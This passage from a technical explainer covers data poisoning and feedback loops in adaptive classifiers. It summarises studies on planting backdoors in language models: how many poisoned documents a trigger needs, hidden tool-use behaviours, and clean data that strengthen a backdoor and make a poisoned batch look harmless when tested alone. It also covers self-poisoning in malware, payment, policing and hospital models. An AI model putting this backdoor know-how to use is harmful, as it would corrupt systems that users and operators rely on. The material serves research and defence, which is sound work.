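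Kearns and Li showed that a learner can guarantee an error rate below a target ε on each class, for any distribution of the data, only if the malicious share of the training data is below ε/(1 + ε). Extra data and faster computers do not change this limit. A target of 10% error requires a malicious share below 9.1%, and a target of 1% requires one below 0.99%.

The proof sets up two situations that the learner, here a mail filter, cannot tell apart. In one world, invoices make up 10% of legitimate mail and coupons make up 10% of spam. In the other, coupons make up 10% of legitimate mail and invoices make up 10% of spam. An adversary in the first world controls one eleventh of the examples under each label, and uses them to add coupons labelled as legitimate and invoices labelled as spam. The remaining ten elevenths are honest. A tenth of the honest legitimate examples are invoices, which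 is one eleventh of all examples with that label, and the same is true of coupons under the spam label. The filter therefore sees equal numbers of invoices and coupons under each label. An adversary in the second world can produce exactly the same data, so any rule the filter chooses will misclassify at least 10% of one class in one of the two worlds.

The formula has the same shape as *D*/(1 + *D*) because both give the point where the attacker's contribution equals the honest contribution that opposes it. But no method can guarantee the target at or above ε/(1 + ε), whereas *D*/(1 + *D*) is only the level below which a particular attack on a particular detector should fail. Kearns and Li also show that when there are finitely many possible rules, a learner with enough data can meet the target if the malicious share is below ε/4. It does so by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest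 examples, though finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing.

Random label errors are much less harmful than malicious data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient learning methods can be modified to reach any desired accuracy despite random label errors at any fixed rate below one half. With an adversary, the lowest error rate that any method can guarantee is roughly the share of the training data that is malicious.

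The limit can be far stricter for a learner trained on only one class, as many detectors are when they train on normal data. Kearns and Li considered rules that require certain yes-or-no features to be present or absent. With *n* features, the share of malicious examples such a learner can tolerate is below ε/(*n* − 1), where ε is the target error rate. For 100 features and a 10% target, that is about 0.1%.

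These are worst cases over all possible distributions, so a real classifier may do better. But even where the limit permits good overall accuracy, the attacker still has some influence over which errors remain. An attacker who wants a classifier to flag one popular app needs to cause only a tiny error rate, and so may need to poison only a tiny share of the data.

### When the number matters more than the share

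In experiments on language models, attacks have succeeded with far smaller shares of poisoned data than in the web-traffic tests. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models normally train on more text, and the largest here trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, through the training text.

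With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, which made little difference. So the result can't be explained simply by larger models learning faster and cancelling out the effect of extra data.

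The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The researchers taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports similar results for models that operate software tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, determined whether a hidden behaviour took hold. Near the critical number, success depended on the run's random seed, and the usual measure of training progress gave no warning. However, when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour also appeared without its trigger, so it was no longer hidden.

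This is probably because clean data seldom contradicts a backdoor. In the web detector, every legitimate request influences the same centre that the attacker is trying to move. But clean documents in a language model's training text almost never contain the attacker's trigger, so adding more of them provides little evidence about what should follow it.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour, and Souly and colleagues tested only simple ones. In one set of runs, the attack needed more poisoned examples when each training batch contained many of them. The researchers suspect that the model has to update on poisoned data a certain number of times. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, and they did not test whether it would survive the safety training that normally follows.

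### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes poisoned examples that do little on their own but create a backdoor once the training set also contains similar clean examples.

One of their experiments used a small image classifier, which is closer to the systems that operators deploy as filters and monitors. The researchers took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in one corner and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. They then tested whether the patch would make the classifier mistake these other digits for a 7:

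| Clean images added | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Without clean images of 0 to 4, both the patch and the shapes of those digits predicted the label 7. Diluting the poisoned data with clean images of those digits left only the patch as a reliable predictor, so the classifier relied on it and also labeled other patched digits as 7, even though the attacker had never poisoned them. On patched images of 0 to 4, the backdoor worked almost every time regardless of the clean data.

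The effect was stronger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists for other users, the model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

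They offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. It predicts the strength of the backdoor, *L*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *g*/*P* + *g*/(*t* + *sC*))

Here *P* and *C* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *s* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *t* and *g* describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues chose illustrative values of *t* = 50 and *g* = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 when combined with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. Unrelated clean data (*s* = 0) does not increase the strength. The number of poisoned examples still matters, because *L* cannot exceed 1/(1 + *g*/*P*).

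The formula leaves out some of the experimental results. With enough poisoned examples, one of the language models learned the behaviour without any clean data. The backdoor weakened again when there was so much clean data that an average training batch held less than one poisoned example. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data consistently weakened an attack. Dilution can therefore strengthen an attack, weaken it or make no difference, depending on whether the clean data resemble the poison and whether the poison has a trigger. An operator who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

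### When the share still matters

Honest data do counteract attacks meant to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. The corrupted text contained no trigger, and the shares were larger than in typical backdoor experiments.

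The exponent determines how much an operator gains by removing poison. Halder and colleagues prove that it should usually be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. But in their language models, the fitted exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length.

To explain this, the researchers solved a simpler model in which rare, extreme values carry much of the useful information. The model limits the influence of these values. A higher limit preserves more information but also lets the poison do more damage. In the model, the chance of a value above *x* falls as *x* to the power −*k*. When the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, the damage scales as the poisoned share to the power *k*/(*k* + 2). When data are plentiful, the exponent is 2 − 2/*k*.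 For *k* = 4, these exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so removing nine tenths of the poison would cut the damage to about a fifth in the first case and a thirtieth in the second.

Neither curve has a threshold below which poison does no harm. The link between this simple model and real language models is still a hypothesis, but the measurements show that the poisoned share of the data can affect the amount of general damage even when a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

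### From language models to adaptive classifiers

Whether a classifier can learn exceptions partly determines how far these results apply to it. The web detector has a single centre, so it cannot treat requests with a secret marker differently. The digit experiment showed that a neural network can learn this kind of exception. Kaspersky's test of its own mail filter fits this pattern, since the attack needed far less poison once it used a marker.

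In filters based on word counts, such as SpamBayes, the amount of data an attacker needs depends on the word. To change the score of a word that appears in legitimate messages, the attacker has to outweigh those messages, so the attacker's share of the training mail matters. A made-up word doesn't appear in legitimate mail, so a few spam messages can give it a high spam score, however large the mail archive is.

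The amount of data an attacker needs also depends on how the system fills its store. The poisoned documents in the language-model experiments all reached the training set, but an adaptive classifier may keep only a sample of what it receives. Suppose a service receives a million items a week and stores 10,000 of them at random. If an attacker sends 250 poisoned items, only two or three are likely to be stored. To get 250 stored, the attacker would have to send 25,000, or 2.5% of the traffic, and twice as many if the traffic doubled. Under random sampling, the attacker therefore has to supply a certain share of the traffic rather than a fixed number of items. A rule that favours certain items, such as those with the highest scores, protects the system less well because the attacker can design items to meet it.

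When a store discards old items, an attacker has limited time to build up enough poisoned ones. If items stay for 20 weeks on average, an attacker who needs 250 in the store at once must get 12 or 13 admitted every week. Discarding old items protects a detector that recomputes everything from its current store, but a neural network that keeps its parameters between updates may retain a backdoor after the poisoned items are gone. Souly and colleagues saw backdoors weaken gradually during clean training, which suggests that a backdoor could take a long time to fade.

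## When a classifier's own decisions shape its training data

Even without an attacker, the mail filter described earlier stored spam it had wrongly delivered, which could make it deliver more spam. Similar feedback loops can form in malware detectors, payment monitors and hospital alarms, but they work in different ways and leave different faults in the data.

### Three kinds of feedback loop

Let θ*ₜ* be the classifier in use during period *t*, and *D*(θ*ₜ*) the training data that results from using it. The operator trains the next classifier, θ*ₜ*₊₁, on *D*(θ*ₜ*). *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses this notation to describe how a model's mistakes enter its later labels. A feedback loop exists if a different classifier, given the same incoming items, would have led to different training data. If the data would have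 been the same, the classifier may still suffer from drift or poisoning, but its decisions are not the cause.

A classifier may be retrained on labels it produced itself. Suppose a malware detector examines 1,000 apps and misses 20 of the 100 that are malicious. If the operator uses the detector's verdicts as labels, the next training set contains 20 malicious apps labelled harmless.

A classifier's decisions may also determine which outcomes its operator sees. Suppose a bank refuses 200 of 1,000 loan applicants because its model predicts that 80 of the 200 would default, when only 50 would have. The bank records outcomes only for the 800 people who got loans, so it never learns that its prediction for the others was too high.

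Finally, the decision may change the outcome itself. A hospital alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Staff respond and prevent 10 of these cases, so the hospital records 30 deteriorations. A model trained on those records will underestimate how likely such patients are to deteriorate without the alarm.

Nobody tampered with any of this data. An expert could correct the 20 wrong labels by re-examining the apps, but an audit of the bank's and the hospital's records would find no errors. The bank's data is incomplete, and the hospital's data accurately describes patients whose care the alarm had already changed.

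### When the model writes the labels

Analysts cannot label new malware fast enough to keep detectors current. Detectors can instead train on pseudo-labels, their own predictions for new samples, which are available immediately and need no analyst. This training can make a detector more or less accurate, depending on how much the malware has changed since the last update.

Suppose a detector gives each app a suspicion score. It sets its threshold midway between the average scores of the apps it has labelled harmless and those it has labelled malicious. Harmless apps score from 0 to 2 and average 1, while malware scores from 6 to 10 and averages 8, so the threshold is 4.5. Each month, the detector labels 200 harmless and 200 malicious apps and recalculates the averages from its own labels.

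If the malware drifts to scores spread evenly from 4 to 8, the detector labels the 25 malicious apps that score below 4.5 as harmless. These errors raise the average score of apps labelled harmless to 1.36, but the average for apps labelled malicious falls to 6.25, so the threshold drops from 4.5 to 3.8. The detector now catches all the malware, even though it trained on 25 wrong labels.

If the malware's scores instead jump to between 2 and 4, the detector labels all 200 malicious apps harmless. It has no new examples labelled malicious, so it keeps the old malicious average of 8. The missed apps double the harmless average to 2. This raises the threshold to 5, further above the malware's scores, and later updates repeat the mistake.

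Many systems try to keep a model from learning its own mistakes by training only on pseudo-labels that it assigns with high confidence. But a model can be confident and wrong, and training on a mistake makes it more confident in that mistake. Researchers call this self-poisoning, although no attacker is involved.

### Self-poisoning in malware detection

*DroidEvolver* introduced an Android malware detector that updates itself without true labels. It uses the combined verdict of five simple models as the pseudo-label for retraining any of them that has become outdated. The evaluation used 33,294 harmless and 34,722 malicious apps.

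Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, removed sources of bias from the original evaluation of DroidEvolver and found that the detector's performance soon deteriorated as it poisoned itself. They traced this to flaws in how it created and used pseudo-labels, and built a more robust version, DroidEvolver++. They still considered pseudo-labels promising if developers design the updates with great care.

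One source of bias was the unrealistic share of malware in the test data. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 2% and misses 20% of malware. If half of 1,000 apps are malicious, it correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 10, so about 2% of its "malicious" labels are wrong. If only 5% are malicious, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 19, so 32% of those labels are wrong. The share of "harmless" labels that are wrong falls from 17% to 1%. Testing with an unrealistic share of malware can therefore mislead researchers about which pseudo-labels are safe to use.

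In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) compared several self-training methods on five collections of real files, including malware. They simulated deployment by training each detector on early files and then replaying later ones in order. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of flags that are correct. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many decision trees.

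| Test data | DroidEvolver++ | XGBoost, never updated | XGBoost with ADAPT | XGBoost retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android, 2020–21) | 34.7 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android, 2013–18) | 42.3 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| BODMAS (Windows, 2020) | 90.8 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows, 2018) | 76.9 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files (2012) | 60.8 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

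DroidEvolver++ did worse than an XGBoost model that was never updated. This comparison may exaggerate the harm from self-poisoning, because DroidEvolver++ uses simpler models that may have been less accurate from the start. The error rates of Adaptive Random Forest, another self-training method, show the harm more clearly. It came to label most files malicious in EMBER, wrongly flagging 92% of harmless ones, and most files harmless in the PDF collection, missing 80% of malware.

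ADAPT also trains on its own verdicts, but it retrains on these together with the original labelled data. It has separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless software, because malware drifts more and models become less confident about it. Each month, ADAPT moves each threshold part of the way towards the model's average confidence in that class. For example, if the malware threshold is 0.9, average confidence is 0.7 and the threshold moves halfway, the new threshold is 0.8. ADAPT also trains on blends of pairs of files, which discourages overconfidence.

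With these precautions, pseudo-labels usually helped. Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT with three types of model on the five collections. It raised the F1 score in 12 of the 15 combinations and lowered it by 0.1 or 0.2 points in the other three. On Drebin, where drift did the most damage, XGBoost with ADAPT gained about half as much as XGBoost retrained on true labels. On APIGraph it gained about a third as much, and its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 2.3%.

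"Harmless" and "malicious" pseudo-labels also carry different risks. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) observed that new malware tends to resemble harmless software, so an uncertain "harmless" verdict is often wrong, while an uncertain "malicious" verdict is usually right. MORPH therefore accepts uncertain malware labels but only the most confident harmless ones. This exposes the model to unfamiliar malware, but the later ADAPT paper reports that MORPH has a high false positive rate. *LFreeDA* (2025) avoids repeated self-training because it could cause self-poisoning, and uses unlabelled new files to adapt the model that produces the pseudo-labels.

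### When decisions hide the outcomes

A bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions select which cases receive a label.

Payment monitors have the same problem. Suppose a monitor receives 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It blocks 80 of the frauds and 120 genuine payments. Cardholders later dispute the 20 frauds that went through. If the operator trains only on completed payments, the fraud rate in the data is 0.2% instead of 1%, and the data contain few examples of the frauds the monitor was best at catching. The retrained monitor may start to let those frauds through.

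The operator could instead label every blocked payment as fraud, using the model's own decisions to fill in the missing outcomes. The training data would then contain 220 payments labelled as fraud, of which 120 (55%) were legitimate. Some customers will call to confirm a blocked payment, which supplies a true label, but others will just use another card.

Selective labels make some errors last much longer than others. Suppose the bank in the earlier example based its prediction on ten early borrowers with short credit histories, four of whom defaulted. If the true default rate is 25%, a sample of ten will include four or more defaults about 22% of the time. But the bank refuses any group with a predicted default rate above 30%, so it stops lending to these applicants and gets no evidence that it was wrong. If the bank had instead predicted a 20% default rate for a group whose true rate was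 40%, it would have kept lending and discovered the error after 200 more loans and about 80 defaults.

The bank's own accuracy figures won't reveal the mistaken refusals either, because it can calculate them only for people who received loans.

### The urn model of predictive policing

Selective labels can also turn a small difference between two groups into a large one. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) studies this effect in software that sends police to districts according to how much crime officers have discovered there. Officers can discover crime only where they patrol.

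In the model, an urn contains balls of two colours, one for each of two districts, A and B. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Let *p* be the share of balls that belong to A, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of discovering a crime on a patrol of each district. The expected number of new balls per day is:

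- *pa* for district A
- (1 − *p*)*b* for district B

If the police patrolled in proportion to crime, A's share of patrols would be *a*/(*a* + *b*). But A's share of new balls also depends on how often the police already go there. As Adam and colleagues summarise the result, all patrols eventually go to the district with the higher crime rate, even if the difference is small.

How quickly this happens depends on the rates at which patrols discover crime in the two districts, *a* in A and *b* in B. If both districts start with ten balls, then, ignoring random variation, the number of balls for B stays close to 10 × (*n*/10)^(*b*/*a*), where *n* is the number for A. Suppose patrols discover crime 20% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B. When A has 1,000 balls, B has about 100, so A receives 91% of patrols, although its share in proportion to crime would be 67%. With a smaller difference,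 such as 60% and 50%, A still receives only about 76% of patrols when it has 10,000 balls. The police may therefore take a very long time to reach the extreme described in the proof.

Ensign and colleagues propose counting fewer of the discoveries from heavily patrolled districts. A crime discovered in A adds a ball only with probability 1 − *p*, and one discovered in B only with probability *p*. The expected numbers of new balls for A and B become *p*(1 − *p*)*a* and *p*(1 − *p*)*b*. Patrol rates now contribute the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*), to both districts, so A's share settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*). Crimes that residents report do not depend on patrols, so they weaken the loop, but they do not remove it.

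This is a mathematical model, not an observation of a police force, and it uses only past counts for each district. Most classifiers use many features of each case, so a bank might learn something about refused applicants from similar people who received loans. The correction works only if the police sometimes visit both districts. Similarly, a bank that refuses everyone in a group has no outcomes to reweight unless it approves some of them at random.

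### Predictions that make themselves come true

Hospital decisions can change the outcomes a model was trained to predict. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors might stop treatment and offer only palliative care, and the patient might then die. The hospital would record the death, and the prediction would look correct.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with 31,269 intensive care records from a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients had died. The researchers trained models on the earliest records and updated them year by year until 2019. Whenever a model predicted that a surviving patient would die, they changed the recorded outcome to death. In most tests, the models initially had a false positive rate of 20%.

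With these assumptions, the loop quickly contaminates the data. Among 1,000 patients, 100 die and the model wrongly flags 180 of the 900 survivors. The new data then contain 280 recorded deaths, of which 64% are wrong. In the simulation, the false positive rate kept rising with further updates. A model updated every year did better than an unchanged one without the loop, but worse with it.

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, did not always reveal the problem. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. In one test, the AUC stayed steady while the false positive rate rose, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order but flagged more of them.

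Adam and colleagues (2022) tested what speeds up or slows this loop, using a similar simulation and two further datasets on income and credit. On the hospital data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score had a false positive rate of 19%, but a stricter threshold with a rate of 9% gave better results over the long run. When the initial false positive rate was 20%, large neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. At 10%, model size made no clear difference.

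Labeling errors caused by the loop were also harder to find than random ones. On the income data, three methods for finding bad labels all did better than chance on randomly changed labels, but less well on labels changed by the loop. On the credit data, none of them did better than chance on the loop's errors.

Both studies describe a worst case in which doctors accept every prediction and every patient wrongly flagged as dying then dies. They show how a feedback loop could develop but do not measure one in a hospital.

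### Predictions that prevent themselves

Most hospital alarms are meant to prevent the deterioration they predict. If an alarm leads to treatment and the patient recovers, the hospital's records show a patient who looked very ill but did not deteriorate. The next model trained on those records may learn that such patients are safe.

Liley and colleagues analysed this problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021). In their causal account, a patient's condition affects the outcome directly and also through the score, because doctors see the score and act on it. Developers who retrain on the recorded outcomes mix the two effects. After repeated updates, the scores may either settle at a value that reflects their own influence or alternate between two values.

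Suppose a group of patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment. Doctors treat anyone with a score above 30%, and treatment halves the risk. The first model scores these patients at 40%, so doctors treat them and 20% deteriorate. The next model, trained only on the latest outcomes, scores them at 20%. Doctors stop treating them, the risk returns to 40%, and the cycle repeats.

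If doctors adjust their effort gradually, the scores can settle instead. For example, if treatment lowers the risk to 40% × (1 − score), successive scores are 40%, 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, converging on 28.6%. The final score correctly predicts what happens to patients whose doctors see it, but it is a poor guide to who needs treatment, because the risk without treatment is still 40%. Developers can avoid the problem by estimating the risk without treatment, but they need to know which treatments the score prompted and how well those treatments worked.

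Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the loop with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one scenario, they divided intensive care records into ten periods and, after each period, retrained a model that predicted death. They assumed that some of the model's correct warnings would prevent deaths (5% at the lowest rate they tested), and changed those outcomes to survival.

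After one round of retraining at that rate, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and specificity, the share of survivors that the model did not flag, fell from 44% to 27%. The decline levelled off after two or three rounds. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 60% without the feedback loop and 48% with it. Raising the share of effective warnings from 5% to 50% reduced the average only to 41%.

The damage is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, perhaps partly because the simulation also assumed some neglect, changing the outcome to death for 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly cleared. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die and a model with 44% specificity flags 90 of those 100, preventing 5% of the flagged deaths changes four or five labels, and neglect changes about four more. The researchers reset the threshold after each update to catch 90% of recorded deaths, so a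 few deaths among patients who had looked healthy could lower it considerably. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also harmed models when there was little or no neglect, but the figures above include the effect of neglect.

*AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that, in the version of the study published in a medical journal, specificity fell by 9% to 39% of its starting value after one retraining. The researchers recommended simulating each model's update strategy at every hospital that plans to use it.

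A model can also contaminate another model's training data. In another of Vaid and colleagues' scenarios, a hospital used one model to prevent kidney injury and then trained a second one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings were effective, 185 of these patients survived in the simulation, and the second model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

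### Measuring the loop in a working hospital

These simulations depend heavily on how often an alarm changes what happens to a patient. In a 2025 research poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues tried to measure this for CHARTwatch, an early-warning system that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020.

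The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. When they agreed, they were more likely to take further action. The researchers then modelled retraining under different assumptions about how many patients the alerts saved, and considered a rate of 10% closest to what they had observed.

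In the CHARTwatch simulation, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. The first drop in Vaid and colleagues' simulation was much larger, at nearly 10%, even though fewer warnings were effective. The two studies used different models, patients and outcomes, and the CHARTwatch simulation took its assumptions from a working system. Colacci and colleagues observed how clinicians responded to alerts but simulated the retraining, so their study does not show a deployed model deteriorating through its own influence.

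Colacci and colleagues also tested removing every patient who had triggered an alert but had not deteriorated before retraining, because the alert might have saved that patient. They concluded that this may help but also introduces bias. In the earlier example, 100 patients triggered an alert, 40 would have deteriorated without it, and staff saved 10 of them. The rule removes the 70 patients who did not deteriorate, including 60 who were never going to. The remaining 30 all deteriorated, so the group's apparent risk is 100%, although its true risk without the alert was 40%. If no patients had been removed, the apparent risk would have been 30%. The AUC might not reveal this error, because it measures how well a model ranks patients, not whether its predicted risks are accurate.

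Removing every patient the model flagged from the training data, whatever the outcome, avoids this bias. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, this worked almost as well as removing only the labels that were wrong. But it also removes most of the new evidence about the patients at highest risk. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out only the patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction. This improved one measure of accuracy but did not fully restore specificity.

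Alarms that prevent harm can also look inaccurate, which may prompt a hospital to retrain them unnecessarily. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true value. They propose adding back the outcomes that treatment prevented:

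true share of correct alerts = observed share + (outcomes prevented ÷ number of alerts)

If 30 of 100 alerts were followed by deterioration and treatment prevented 10 more deteriorations, the corrected share is 40%. The correction recovered the true values in simulations, but a hospital would first need a reliable estimate of how much the treatment helps. Simply comparing treated and untreated patients will give a wrong estimate if sicker patients are more likely to receive the treatment.

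### When a loop corrects itself

Feedback loops do not always make a classifier worse. Personal mail filters trained on another filter's verdicts did better than that filter, and ADAPT usually improved malware detection. In the 2020 study by Adam and colleagues, a model trained on simple artificial data got worse at first but then recovered, because enough correct labels arrived to outweigh the wrong ones. Developers might reasonably expect many loops to fade without special effort.

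The most direct way to stop an error from growing is to use labels that don't depend on the classifier's decision. A cardholder's dispute can show that the monitor wrongly approved a payment, but it provides no information about blocked payments. A doctor's opinion is less useful once the doctor has seen the model's prediction. Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest asking doctors for their opinion both before and after they see the prediction, for a random sample of patients.

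Human disagreement also helps when people reject some of the model's mistakes. The 2022 simulations compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, where half of the mistakes were kept out of the training data, with a model with a 10% rate, where all of them entered it. The first model deteriorated less, although both produced about the same number of wrong labels at first. Random correction left some accurate labels for every kind of patient that the model tended to misjudge, which probably made the remaining errors harder to learn.

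This protection depends on people noticing that the model has become worse. In the 2020 study, the researchers simulated doctors whose trust in the model fell as its false positive rate on the original training records rose. This slowed the loop for an XGBoost model but not for a random forest, another method based on decision trees. The random forest's false positive rate on those records fell even as it did worse on new patients, so the simulated doctors trusted it more.

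Clean data from before deployment can dilute the errors. Adam and colleagues tested this in 2020 with different amounts of clean training data, running each simulation until a statistical test detected the loop:

| Initial false positive rate | With 100 clean records | With 1,000 clean records |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.4% after 40 new records | 5.1% after 440 new records |
| 10% | 26.5% after 40 new records | 10.0% after 60 new records |
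| 20% | 45.6% after 30 new records | 19.2% after 20 new records |

The top row is the most informative. With 1,000 clean records, the false positive rate hardly changed even though the model had received 11 times as many new records. In the other rows, the test detected the loop so early that the larger training sets had little time to deteriorate.

Fresh data help only if their labels are more accurate than the model's own predictions. Otherwise, frequent updates can speed up the feedback loop. In the 2022 experiments, update frequency made no significant difference when the model kept all its old data. When it trained only on a moving window of recent data, frequent updates did more harm, because the clean records from before deployment eventually dropped out. Discarding old data limits how long an attacker's items stay in the store, but it also removes data that limit the effect of the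 classifier's own mistakes.

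## Threshold models of growing contamination

Some classifiers compare incoming items with a store and then add some of those items to it. This feedback loop may leave a few wrong items in the store, or it may continue until almost everything there is wrong. In July 2026, Balachandran published a model of these classifiers that predicts the outcome from a single curve. This admission curve, q(ρ), gives the expected share of new admissions that are wrong when the store's impurity is ρ. Other researchers have found thresholds for loops that work through retraining or changed outcomes, but crossing a threshold means something different in each case.

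### From bookkeeping to a formula

The mail filter described earlier stores 1,000 messages and replaces 50 random ones each week. Suppose 20 of the stored messages are spam, so impurity is 2%, and 5 of the 50 new messages are spam. On average the filter discards one spam message and gains five. The store then holds 24, and impurity rises to 2.4%. The general rule is:

new impurity = old impurity + (items admitted ÷ items stored) × (wrong share of admissions − old impurity)

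Here that gives 2% + 0.05 × (10% − 2%) = 2.4%. The rule also works for a store that discards nothing, if "items stored" includes the new arrivals. Adding the same 50 messages without removing any gives 25 spam messages among 1,050, or 2.38%.

The steps so far are only arithmetic, but Balachandran then assumes that the expected wrong share of admissions depends only on current impurity. The reasoning is that a wrong item in the store makes similar wrong items look as if they belong, so the classifier admits more of them. The proofs also assume that the number of admissions is fixed before a batch arrives, as it is in the mail filter. The curve has to give more weight to batches with more admissions if that number varies, and it has to average over bursts and quiet periods if unusual items arrive in bursts.

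### Where impurity settles

The store's impurity, ρ, rises when new admissions are more impure than the store and falls when they are less impure. It stays constant only where the two are equally impure, at q(ρ) = ρ, which is where the admission curve meets the diagonal on a graph.

A resting point is stable if the curve's slope there is below one, and unstable if it is above one. Suppose the curve meets the diagonal at 10%. If 11% of admissions are wrong when impurity is 12%, and 9% are wrong when it is 8%, new admissions move the store's impurity back towards 10% from either side. But if 14% are wrong at an impurity of 12%, and 6% are wrong at 8%, any small departure from 10% grows.

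Chance also affects which items enter the store. Probabilists call such processes generalised Pólya urns, a family that includes the policing model described earlier. Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007) reviews them. As *Large deviations for Generalized Polya Urns with arbitrary urn function* (2014) summarises, an urn's share can settle wherever the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, but never where it crosses from below to above.

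Balachandran proves a matching result for a store that keeps growing. Each successive batch is a smaller fraction of the store, so random variation fades and impurity converges to one stable point. If there are several stable points, random variation in the early batches can determine which one it reaches. In a store of fixed size, impurity keeps fluctuating because each batch replaces the same fraction of the store.

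### When the curve is a straight line

In the simplest case, q(ρ) = *a* + *b*ρ. The base error, *a*, is the wrong share of admissions when the store is clean. The feedback slope, *b*, is how much that share rises for each unit of impurity. Setting *a* + *b*ρ equal to ρ gives the resting level:

ρ = *a*/(1 − *b*)

Following the errors through the loop gives the same answer. The base errors contribute *a*, the errors they cause contribute *ab*, the next round contributes *ab*², and so on, for a total of *a*/(1 − *b*). The amplification factor is therefore 1/(1 − *b*).

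Balachandran identifies two routes to complete contamination. If *b* is at least one, any base error above zero is enough, because new admissions always contain a higher share of errors than the store until everything in it is wrong. If *b* is below one, contamination is complete when *a* is at least 1 − *b*, since the formula then gives a resting level of 100% or more. Provided there is some base error, both routes amount to *a* + *b* ≥ 1, which means that a store containing only wrong items would admit only wrong items.

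The critical value of *b* is therefore lower than one. With a base error of 2%, complete contamination begins at *b* = 0.98. The resting level climbs steeply but smoothly to 100% as *b* approaches this value.

Both *a* and *b* can change with the stream rate, so Balachandran also defines a critical stream rate, the lowest at which resting impurity reaches 50%. For a straight-line curve, the 50% cutoff is a convention, because a store at 49% behaves much like one at 51%.

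### The mail filter with feedback

About 2% of the mail that the example filter delivered was spam, so *a* = 0.02. Without feedback, impurity settled at 2%. The table shows what happens with feedback, starting from a clean store and ignoring random variation:

| Feedback slope *b* | Resting impurity | Time to close half the gap | After one year | After five years |
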